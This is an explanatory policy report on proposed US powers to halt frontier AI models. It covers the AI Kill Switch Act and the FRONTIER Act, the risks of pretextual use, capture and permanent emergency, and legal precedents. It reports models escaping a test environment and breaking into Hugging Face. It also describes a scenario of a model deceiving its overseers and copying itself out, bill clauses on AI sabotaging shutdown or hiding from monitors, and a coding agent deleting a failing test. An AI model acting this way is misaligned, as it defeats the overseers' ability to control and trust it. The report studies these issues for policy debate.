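# Standby powers to halt AI: the risks of pretextual use, capture and permanent emergency, and the safeguards against them

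## What a standby power to halt AI is, and three ways it could go wrong

A standby power to halt AI lets an official order an AI developer to stop or restrict the training, release or use of a model, under a law the legislature passed before any crisis. The developers are the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would create such a power. Supporters want it because a model might do serious damage faster than Congress can pass a law. Critics worry that officials would also use it for other purposes.

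### Who could order what

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a serious incident by ordering a large developer to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The other bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's internal use of it after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

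A few terms recur in arguments about both bills. A halt order is a single use of the power against a named developer or model. The trigger is the condition the statute sets for issuing a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened, while the FRONTIER Act requires a danger that is present or close. The finding is the official's formal determination, with reasons, that the facts meet the trigger.

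A halt power lets a developer carry on until an official tells it to stop, whereas licensing requires the developer to get permission before it releases anything. Proposals for strong government powers over frontier developers are older than either bill. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The options it considered included a supervisory authority able to identify and punish violations, and licenses for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. It treated frontier AI as a special case because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is released, and those abilities spread quickly. It also warned that a regulator could stifle innovation or move too slowly for the technology. Even an honest regulator can make those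 mistakes, but the fears about a halt power extend to officials who are dishonest, or who are honest but badly advised.

Congress could also wait and legislate once something has gone wrong. Members would then know which model had failed and how, and could write a remedy to fit. But they would probably act slowly, out of fear, or both. If they legislated in calmer times, they could debate time limits and appeals while no particular company stood accused. However, the authority would then be available to every later official, including some its drafters would never have trusted with it, without a new vote from Congress.

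### Pretext, capture and permanent emergency

A pretext is a stated legal reason that is not the real reason for an official act. Suppose a developer's chief executive criticizes the president on television, and a week later the responsible Secretary orders the company's model offline, citing a security flaw that every rival's model shares. The pretext is hard to prove because the flaw is real. A judge can check whether the facts support the stated reason, but it is much harder to establish whether the Secretary acted for that reason.

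Capture occurs when private parties, here the halted firm's rivals, steer a public power for their own gain. For example, a developer about to lose a large customer to a competitor could send the department an alarming test result for the competitor's model, timed so that the halt order arrives the day before the customer signs. This could work even if nobody in the department is corrupt and the test result is accurate, because the developer gains its advantage by choosing which model to test and when to send the result.

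A permanent emergency is an emergency measure that officials keep renewing long after the situation that prompted it has ended. In a hypothetical case, the Secretary halts a model after a real break-in, and the developer repairs the fault within a month. Six years later, a successor signs the twenty-fourth 90-day renewal because she would get the blame if she lifted the order and something happened. The first order was right, but nobody in office had a reason to end it.

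A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against the others. An expiry date does little for a company ruined by a pretextual order within a month of its being issued. A judge who reviews only the original order may find it sound and never consider whether the twenty-fourth renewal is justified.

### Why AI sharpens the dangers

Governments hold emergency powers over many industries, and officials can abuse any of these powers. One difference with AI is that so few companies would be covered. The AI Kill Switch Act would initially reach only firms that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In an industry with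 thousands of firms, a general rule gives some protection, because an official who bends it to hurt an enemy will also hurt many friends. With so few AI developers, an official can draft a neutral-sounding order knowing exactly whom it will hit, and the remaining developers can guess which of them will gain the customers. Small numbers also help the target in one way, because any halt order would be national news and the company could afford very good lawyers.

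The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. The AI Kill Switch Act would permit an order if, for example, a model concealed a capability from a monitoring system. Confirming that would mean reading logs and test results on the developer's own computers, and a judge or a member of Congress would mostly have to take an expert's word for it. Many of the experts work for the developers. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues had six lead authors, of whom two gave OpenAI as their affiliation and one gave Google DeepMind. The people who build these systems tend to know them best, so these affiliations don't discredit the paper. But a department that depends on such people for advice about one developer will get some of it from that developer's competitors.

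Secrecy makes checking even harder, though some of it is justified. A detailed public account of how a model got through a company's defenses could help the next attacker, and developers will volunteer less information if their trade secrets leak. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. The executive branch already keeps some of its work on AI secret. In an order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to volunteer for tests of their models' cyber capabilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The framework for those reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written on behalf of a coalition of advocates, urged the president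 to publish it. ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that accepts a government role in AI and whose president has praised the AI Kill Switch Act.

Even a short halt could cost a developer a lot of money. A developer at the bottom of the AI Kill Switch Act's range, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If it lost all of that for 45 days (the longest that a provisional order, issued before a full finding, could last under the FRONTIER Act), it would lose about $62 million, even if every customer came back afterwards. For the largest developers, a halt could also disrupt fundraising. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus for a stock-market listing that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion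 from private investors. A halt order during either effort could do harm that a court victory months later would not repair. An official might therefore win concessions just by threatening an order, which would leave a judge very little to review.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

An incident in July 2026 pushed halt powers up the congressional agenda. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attacking agent combined a GPT model with another that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said the evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced and complex attacks. But no human had directed them at another company, according to the Washington Examiner's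 *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

Both bills reached the House within days, on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. The break-in drew attention to the bills but probably did not prompt them. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack only that week. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was still trying in late August to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

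Neither bill has become law, and no federal statute in force grants a standby power to halt AI. Officials who want to restrict a model have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out in a statement quoted by Roll Call that there is also no law guaranteeing that the companies can shut their systems down. The AI Kill Switch Act would address both gaps by requiring large developers to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and by giving the Secretary the authority to order a halt.

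Progress in the House has been slow. Subramanyam had hoped for a markup, where committee members amend a bill and vote on it, in September. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that on 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to set a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails (the FRONTIER Act fits that description) and said the vote might not come until the next year. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire then. A vote "next year" would therefore almost certainly be on a new bill. Sponsors often reintroduce their old text, but they do not have to.

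Meanwhile the White House has relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order of the same day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The companies undertook to set up four layers of control, as webindia123 reported in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

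- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four is a halt provision. When an auditor finds a fault, the company must deal with it, but no official gains authority to stop a model if the company does not. As Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying these steps would make audits compulsory, but it would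 not create a power to halt a model.

### Three positions

Some people oppose giving the government any standing power to halt AI, because they expect officials to misuse it eventually and think Congress can act in a real emergency. Others want a fast, broad power with few preconditions, because they think an order that has to wait weeks for findings and hearings will come too late to stop a model that is already doing harm. A third group would grant a narrow power with a demanding trigger and short time limits. They would also add an exclusivity clause, which makes that statute the only lawful way to order a halt, so that an official who cannot meet its terms cannot use another law instead.

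## The case against any standing halt power

Someone can think AI is dangerous and still oppose every version of a halt power. The best-known warnings about how officials use emergency powers come from Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general.

### Jackson's two warnings

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, and Justice Jackson agreed in a separate opinion. He granted that broad presidential powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. But he noted that the framers of the Constitution knew about emergencies and provided almost no special powers for them, and he suspected they feared such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". One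 of his examples was Weimar Germany, whose constitution let the president suspend basic rights in a crisis. Over 13 years, governments of every political shade used that clause a total of more than 250 times.

Eight years earlier, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a wartime order excluding Americans of Japanese descent from parts of the West Coast. Jackson dissented. He reasoned that a bad military order usually ends with the emergency, but a ruling that the order was constitutional remains as precedent. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

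Neither opinion is about a law like the AI bills. Truman acted without a statute, and the dissent in Korematsu was a warning to judges. In Youngstown, Jackson also accepted that emergency powers could be compatible with free government if their control was "lodged elsewhere than in the Executive who exercises them". A halt power that Congress grants and supervises could meet that condition. Opponents of any halt power therefore have to go further than Jackson and argue that outside control would fail in practice.

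### How a dormant power comes into use

Opponents of a standing halt power argue first that it would make halt orders easier to issue. Without a halt statute, an official who wants to stop a model has to stretch some other law to cover it, persuade the department's lawyers and risk losing in court. Under a halt statute she would only have to sign a finding, so officials would issue some orders that were not worth the trouble before, including some with bad motives.

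Losing in court may not deter presidents much either. Kevin Schmidt, in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), argues that they have little to lose by trying, because emergency measures take effect at once, courts move slowly, and the underlying law is still there for the next attempt. He cites President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt under a 2003 law meant to protect members of the armed forces, and President Trump's global tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on foreign transactions, both of which the Supreme Court struck down.

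Each use of a halt power makes the next one easier. Suppose the department issues its first halt order after a real break-in, and its second because a model might be capable of carrying one out. By the fifth, it has trained staff, standard forms and four earlier findings to copy from, and a company that objects that the order is extraordinary will be told it is routine.

Later officials inherit both the statute and the precedents. Schmidt, whose group is on the right, worries about what the next Democratic president will do. Members of Congress and outside groups pressed Biden to declare a climate emergency in 2022, and progressive organizations have since endorsed using IEEPA to stop trade in fossil fuels. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, makes much the same argument about a Republican. He counted executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency, excluding those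 under IEEPA, and found that Trump issued roughly as many in one year of his second term as any of his predecessors had in an entire presidency. One declared a "National Energy Emergency" on his first day back in office. The administration called insufficient energy production and generation an unusual and extraordinary threat, and agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants from closing. Diamond doubts the stated reason because the same administration was blocking wind power.

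Diamond works for an environmental law organization, and his count is crude, since it depends on a word appearing in the text. It also complicates the argument from availability. Earlier presidents had most of the same statutes, and Diamond says they largely kept the non-IEEPA powers for genuine crises. So having the powers did not by itself lead presidents to use them routinely; a lot depended on who was president. Opponents can reply that nobody drafting a law in 2026 knows who will hold office in 2036. That's a good reply, but it supports the claim that some presidents would seriously abuse the power, which is more modest than Jackson's claim. Congress would have to weigh that abuse against the damage a halt might prevent.

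### Breaking the law openly

Without a halt statute, an official might have to break the law to stop a model that was attacking hospitals. In *Chaos and Rules*, written after the attacks of September 11, the legal scholar Gross (2003) defended such lawbreaking in violent crises such as rebellion and terrorism. He thought that emergency measures written into law tend to become normal, and that governments then want stronger ones. He preferred to leave the law alone and let officials break it when they believe catastrophe is near, provided they do so openly and then submit to the judgment of the public.

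The public can ratify what the official did, for instance through a law protecting her from lawsuits, a pardon or re-election. If it refuses, she may face prosecution or have to pay damages. She has to act without knowing which will happen. Gross wants that uncertainty because it makes acting illegally riskier and should discourage anyone who isn't sure the danger is real. His proposal also avoids the problem Jackson saw in Korematsu, because an act that remains unlawful sets no legal precedent. Jackson's own dissent leaned toward a similar view, suggesting that civilian courts should perhaps not try to hold military commanders to constitutional limits in wartime (Barrett 2005).

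An AI halt is a hard case for this theory. Suppose a model running on a developer's servers is breaking into hospital networks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security phones the chief executive to ask her to stop it. If she agrees, the company can stop the model without anyone breaking the law. But if she hesitates and her lawyers ask what law requires the company to comply, the Secretary has to say that there isn't one. Cutting off paying customers could put the company in breach of its contracts, with no government order to cite in its defense. The Secretary also can't promise that the public will ratify any of this later.

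The officials in Gross's theory can usually act through people they command, as Lincoln could with soldiers. But the Secretary needs the developer's engineers, who know where the model is running and hold the credentials to stop it. Without their help, she would have to use force, such as sending agents into several data centers or cutting their power, which could take many hours and knock out unrelated services. A commenter on *RTFB*, a blog post by thezvi about a model AI bill, wondered whether the government would fire missiles at Google's data centers and argue about the legality afterwards.

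Gross's deterrent has also weakened since he wrote. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Congress could repair part of the scheme by shielding companies that comply with an emergency request, without giving anyone the power to compel them. This would let a willing developer act quickly, but developers could still refuse, so without a standing power, a halt within hours would depend heavily on the developer's goodwill.

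### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress has argued over a similar power before. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman (independent), Susan Collins (Republican) and Tom Carper (Democrat) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" and order measures to protect critical infrastructure, including privately owned systems, from an actual or imminent attack. EPIC's *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010) noted that these measures could not override the main federal surveillance laws. The measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and the version that came out of committee required Congress's approval to extend them beyond 120 days.

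The Homeland Security Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote, according to SC Magazine's *Senate committee passes major cybersecurity legislation*, but opponents were already calling it an internet kill switch. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported that critics saw "the potential for absolute power", and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that officials could shut down or limit traffic on private systems. Suderman's *Internet kill switch* summed up Lieberman's answer to cyberattacks as putting the president in charge. An earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government order the disconnection of networks, but its sponsors dropped that power because it was so unpopular, according to *Internet kill switch legislation* (2011).

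The 2010 bill expired at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full Senate. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off its country's internet during mass protests. eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011) reported that the three senators condemned this as an attempt to limit criticism of the regime. They were about to reintroduce their own bill and had to explain how it differed from what Egypt had done. The new version, which also failed, explicitly banned shutting down the internet. Horbrook (2011), in *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*, quoted Collins as saying that the new language made this "crystal clear".

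Opponents of halt powers can take some encouragement from this, because a bill with bipartisan sponsors, time limits and a role for Congress still lost public trust over one emergency power. However, the power wasn't the only obstacle. In 2012 the same senators backed a cybersecurity bill without it, and a filibuster blocked that bill after business groups objected to the burden of its security standards. The sponsors had also argued that a 1934 communications law already gave the president broader and vaguer authority over networks in wartime, and the defeat of their bill left that law unchanged.

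### What critics say about the AI bills

The dispute moved to AI in April 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created an agency to license advanced AI. It would also have let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and extending it would have required Congress's approval. During that year, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restricted access to hardware or imposed a moratorium on the whole industry.

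Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called these powers "dictatorial" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He objected that the agency's head could shut down all frontier AI for six months on his own authority, and that after a presidential declaration he could send guards to take over buildings and destroy equipment. He also argued that the agency could easily tighten its rules but would find it hard to loosen them. The group's director replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024) that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. If he is right, Chilson had the time limit wrong, but most of his objection still stands, because one appointee could stop an industry for two months.

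Others attacked the bill on constitutional grounds. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need government permission before publishing. Matt Mittelsteadt, another technology policy analyst, singled out a clause telling judges to amend any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it down. The clause matters because Jackson's tolerance for emergency powers depended on outside controls, including judges. No member of Congress sponsored the bill, though the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept emergency powers in a revised version.

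Critics of the 2026 AI Kill Switch Act have mostly raised engineering objections. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure and calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. CyberScoop's op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to a 1993 encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed to give the government guaranteed access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same opening. The op-ed concedes that a shutdown control would not expose anyone's messages, but an attacker who captured it could cut off banks or power companies that had come to rely on the AI model.

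This worry about the mandatory switch is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against halt orders themselves, which Congress could authorize without requiring any new mechanism. CyberScoop also objects that the bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, which is closer to Jackson's concern. It adds that foreign governments may avoid American AI if Washington can have it switched off, and that Europeans already fear this. It also notes that the draft exempts incidents during structured testing, and so would not cover the kind of incident that alarmed Congress in July.

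*The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch* traces most of the organizations supporting the bill to one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Shared funding is a reason to discount the coalition's apparent breadth, but it is little evidence of how a Secretary would use the power.

### Stopping a model without a halt law

The main reply to all these critics is that the government can already stop a model, but only by worse means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this case in 2024. He accepted that a government allowed to break the law in emergencies will create emergencies, but he disliked it even more when officials break the law without that permission, or "do it anyway and call it something else". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reviewed the laws that officials might use. It rated export controls, the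 International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act (a Cold War law on industrial production) among the most promising, and listed the Communications Act of 1934 as a weaker option.

Officials have since tried one of them, export controls, which took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline in June 2026 after the government concluded that their guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the episode shows the need for his bill, because Washington had to improvise with a trade law that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown. ARI (2026) went further in August, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". But ARI wants federal AI legislation, and the administration describes its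 review framework as voluntary.

Lieu also points out that federal agencies already order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. Few people consider these standing powers dangerous. They are an imperfect guide to AI, because they apply to industries with many firms and to defects that outsiders can usually test for. Still, they count against the idea that every standing power of this kind ends in abuse.

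Refusing to pass a halt law, then, won't stop the government from halting models. Opponents can answer that a new law would make halts easier, because it would add to the existing laws and remove the objection that Congress never meant them for AI. Some opponents dislike the improvised use of old laws just as much. When President Biden used the Defense Production Act for his 2023 order on AI, Rep. Nancy Mace complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset" (The Washington Times, 2024).

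Opponents of a standing power can also draw on the steel case. In 1947 Congress considered and rejected giving the president power to seize plants in labor disputes, and this counted against Truman in court. Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If Congress deliberately rejected a halt power, a judge might scrutinize the next improvised halt more closely. But Truman was claiming an inherent power, whereas the Commerce Department can point to an export statute, and a bill's death in committee is weak evidence of what Congress wants. To be confident of stopping improvised halts, opponents would need Congress to pass a law forbidding them. Such a law would be close to the exclusivity clause that supporters of a narrow power favor.

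## The case for a fast power with few preconditions

Supporters of a fast power fear that a model could do most of its damage within hours of escaping its developer's control, so they would postpone the hearing, the proof and any arguments about who pays until after the halt order.

### Harm that outruns a hearing

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible emergency of this kind. A company uses a new model to automate its own research, and preliminary estimates suggest the work is going ten times faster. Tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team fears it may soon hack its way out of the company's systems and copy itself to a remote data center. The company keeps using the model because it expects a less careful competitor to build something similar. Nobody outside the company has been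 harmed yet, and a judge would have little evidence beyond worrying test results.

A delay of hours matters because models are easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection could transfer in under fifteen minutes. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few are enough to run it. Barnett therefore rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The developer can delete its own copy, but it may be unable to prove that no others exist.

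A mistaken halt is much easier to undo than a disaster, which is the best argument for acting on weak evidence. If a day's delay could allow $10 billion of damage, a one-day halt that costs the smallest covered developer $1.4 million is worthwhile even if the chance that the alarm is real is only one in 7,000. But the same calculation would justify another halt the next day, and every day after that, for as long as anyone can describe a small chance of disaster. It also leaves out the harm to hospitals and banks that rely on the model, and it assumes that the official estimates the danger honestly.

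Acting quickly also requires somebody to notice the problem. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, calls detection "the real bottleneck" in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. He points out that switching off an agent doesn't remove any foothold it has already gained in a victim's network, and that nobody has defined what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. Many of Wasil and colleagues' recommendations would help with detection and preparation, including auditors inside AI companies, regular staff interviews, a hotline, preset triggers and emergency drills.

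If a model can copy itself in fifteen minutes, even a Secretary with no preconditions will probably be too late. Only the company's engineers or an automatic safeguard could act in time. A government order would be more useful when the damage builds over days, or when a developer can see the danger but won't stop for fear of falling behind its competitors.

### Posner and Vermeule on deference

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about security and civil liberties after September 11, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that courts and legislators should give the executive wide latitude in an emergency. They accepted that the executive would make mistakes, but they saw little reason to expect judges to correct more mistakes than they introduced, because judges know less about the threat and act more slowly. Careful review is worth having in ordinary times, when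 delay does little harm, but each day of review does more harm in an emergency.

They also rejected the fear behind Gross's proposal, that emergency measures tend to become normal. American governments had restricted civil liberties in several wars and relaxed the restrictions afterwards, and Posner and Vermeule thought critics had not convincingly explained how such measures would become permanent. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that statutes and courts do little to restrain modern presidents, who are restrained mainly by elections, public opinion and their need for credibility.

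On this view, Congress should let the Secretary issue orders on broad grounds and with immediate effect, and judges should review them lightly. But the argument that judges should defer because the government knows more is weaker for AI than for terrorism. The government usually has the secret intelligence about a terrorist plot, but it depends largely on the developer for evidence about a model, so the Secretary may know little more than the judge. This doesn't show that anyone should defer to the developer instead, since it has reasons to play down the danger.

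Public opinion may not protect an unpopular company either. Millions of customers would notice if their AI model stopped working, but if the Secretary cited a secret security threat, they would struggle to judge whether to blame the Secretary or the developer.

### The "Off Switch" agenda

Some supporters of a fast power want it as the first step toward a much longer halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think AI development on its present course is likely to end in human extinction.

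Barnett and Scher's plan begins with a rapid response to urgent threats, such as a rogue system. A short pause would follow, and then a global moratorium, "potentially lasting decades", until researchers had robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe. Barnett and Scher say they do not yet know what all of those problems are. They see too little political support to ask governments to start the moratorium now, so they want governments to build the capacity for one and keep the option open.

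They concede that an Off Switch "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends", but answer that careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the risk. Comparing four possible futures, they rate their own plan as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in something harmful, such as a stable authoritarian regime. They rate the lock-in risk of today's light-touch approach as medium too, and that of a US government race to superintelligence as high. These ratings come from two people who already favor the plan. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would probably accept less authoritarian risk to prevent it. A purely American halt power would also have to rely on careful design alone, because no other governments would share the enforcement.

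The agenda also makes it harder to say what counts as a permanent emergency. Under this plan, a twenty-year halt could be a success, so its length alone wouldn't show that officials were abusing it. Someone would have to keep checking whether the danger remained. Enforcing the halt would take far more than orders to a handful of companies. Barnett describes gathering AI chips into monitored data centers and restricting research that makes training more efficient, possibly with regular interviews of researchers about their work.

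### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The AI Kill Switch Act, which is H.R. 9917 in the House of Representatives, is much more modest. It would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text before the House of Representatives lists four kinds:

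- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

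None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission, but it doesn't limit the definition to them. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If that counts, a Secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer.

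Before making the determination, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement or have to hear from the developer first. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include stopping inference (running the model to produce outputs), ending all user access, suspending particular users or shutting the system down. The developer must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The agency would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

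A developer that disobeys could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations of the section carry up to $2 million a day. The developer gets a chance at a hearing before either penalty, but not before the shutdown. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, $20 million is more than 14 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15 percent, so a very large developer might be tempted to keep its model running and pay. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

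The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, including the determination, the actions ordered and the company affected, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

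Although the bill is meant for emergencies, it would give a developer 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary had no other source of information, a dangerous model could keep running for two weeks before anyone considered an order.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill has no expiry date for orders, no duty to publish the reasons for them and no role for an inspector general. It also has no procedure for ending an order. The deadlines for reconsideration and judicial review both run from the date of the original order, so a developer that fixed its model in the fourth month would have missed both. The developer's lawyers could argue that the order was no longer proportionate to the immediacy of the incident, but they would have to persuade the Secretary or find a route to court under general administrative law.

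The need for speed gives Congress a reason to let the Secretary act before a hearing, but it doesn't justify these omissions. Making the order expire after 45 days, requiring a published explanation in the second week or requiring an audit in the third month would not delay the shutdown. A supporter of the fast power could accept all three, although an expiry date might cause trouble if the danger lasted longer than expected.

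The bill would also require the Secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds of $500 million in revenue and $100 million in computing costs are only a starting point. This flexibility makes sense because a company that spent billions on a model but sold nothing would initially fall outside the bill. But the Secretary could consider any factor that seemed relevant, and could redraw the definition to catch one company or spare another. The Secretary would have to make these changes by rule, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments, so they would at least be visible.

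The power to suspend particular users could be easier to misuse. Developers would have to be able to cut off any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Terms of service forbid many things unrelated to catastrophe. After a real incident, a Secretary might use a minor breach as grounds for cutting off a newspaper or a political campaign. The order would still have to be proportionate, but the bill gives the developer the right to appeal, and the developer may not care much about one customer. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to cut off users the Secretary identified when there had been no incident.

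### Where the descriptions and the text differ

Under the bill's text, the Secretary could order a system slowed or shut down only after an incident has occurred, but some descriptions make the power sound more preventive. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the Secretary could slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", a phrase Computer Weekly repeated. In the same release, Brad Carson of ARI describes a power to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" do appear in the bill, but in a passage about the technical capabilities that companies should maintain. Under that passage, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to respond to such a risk in stages, for example by slowing a model down or going back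 to an earlier version, but would gain no further power to issue orders.

The actions Congress listed also all concern the use of a system, not its training. The list is open-ended, so a Secretary might try to order a pause in training as a proportionate response to an incident, but the developer could cite that pattern in reply. This gap matters if Barnett is right that governments most likely need to prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards is so much harder.

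Congressman Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI break-in and the export controls on Anthropic's models, but the text fits neither case well. The concern about Anthropic's models was their capabilities, and a dangerous capability alone is not a covered incident. The OpenAI break-in would probably fall under the exemption for testing, though a lawyer could argue that the exemption stopped applying when the models escaped the controlled environment.

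### The UK's "last-resort" powers

In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in 2026 by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from eleven other MPs from several parties. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill, worked with him on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

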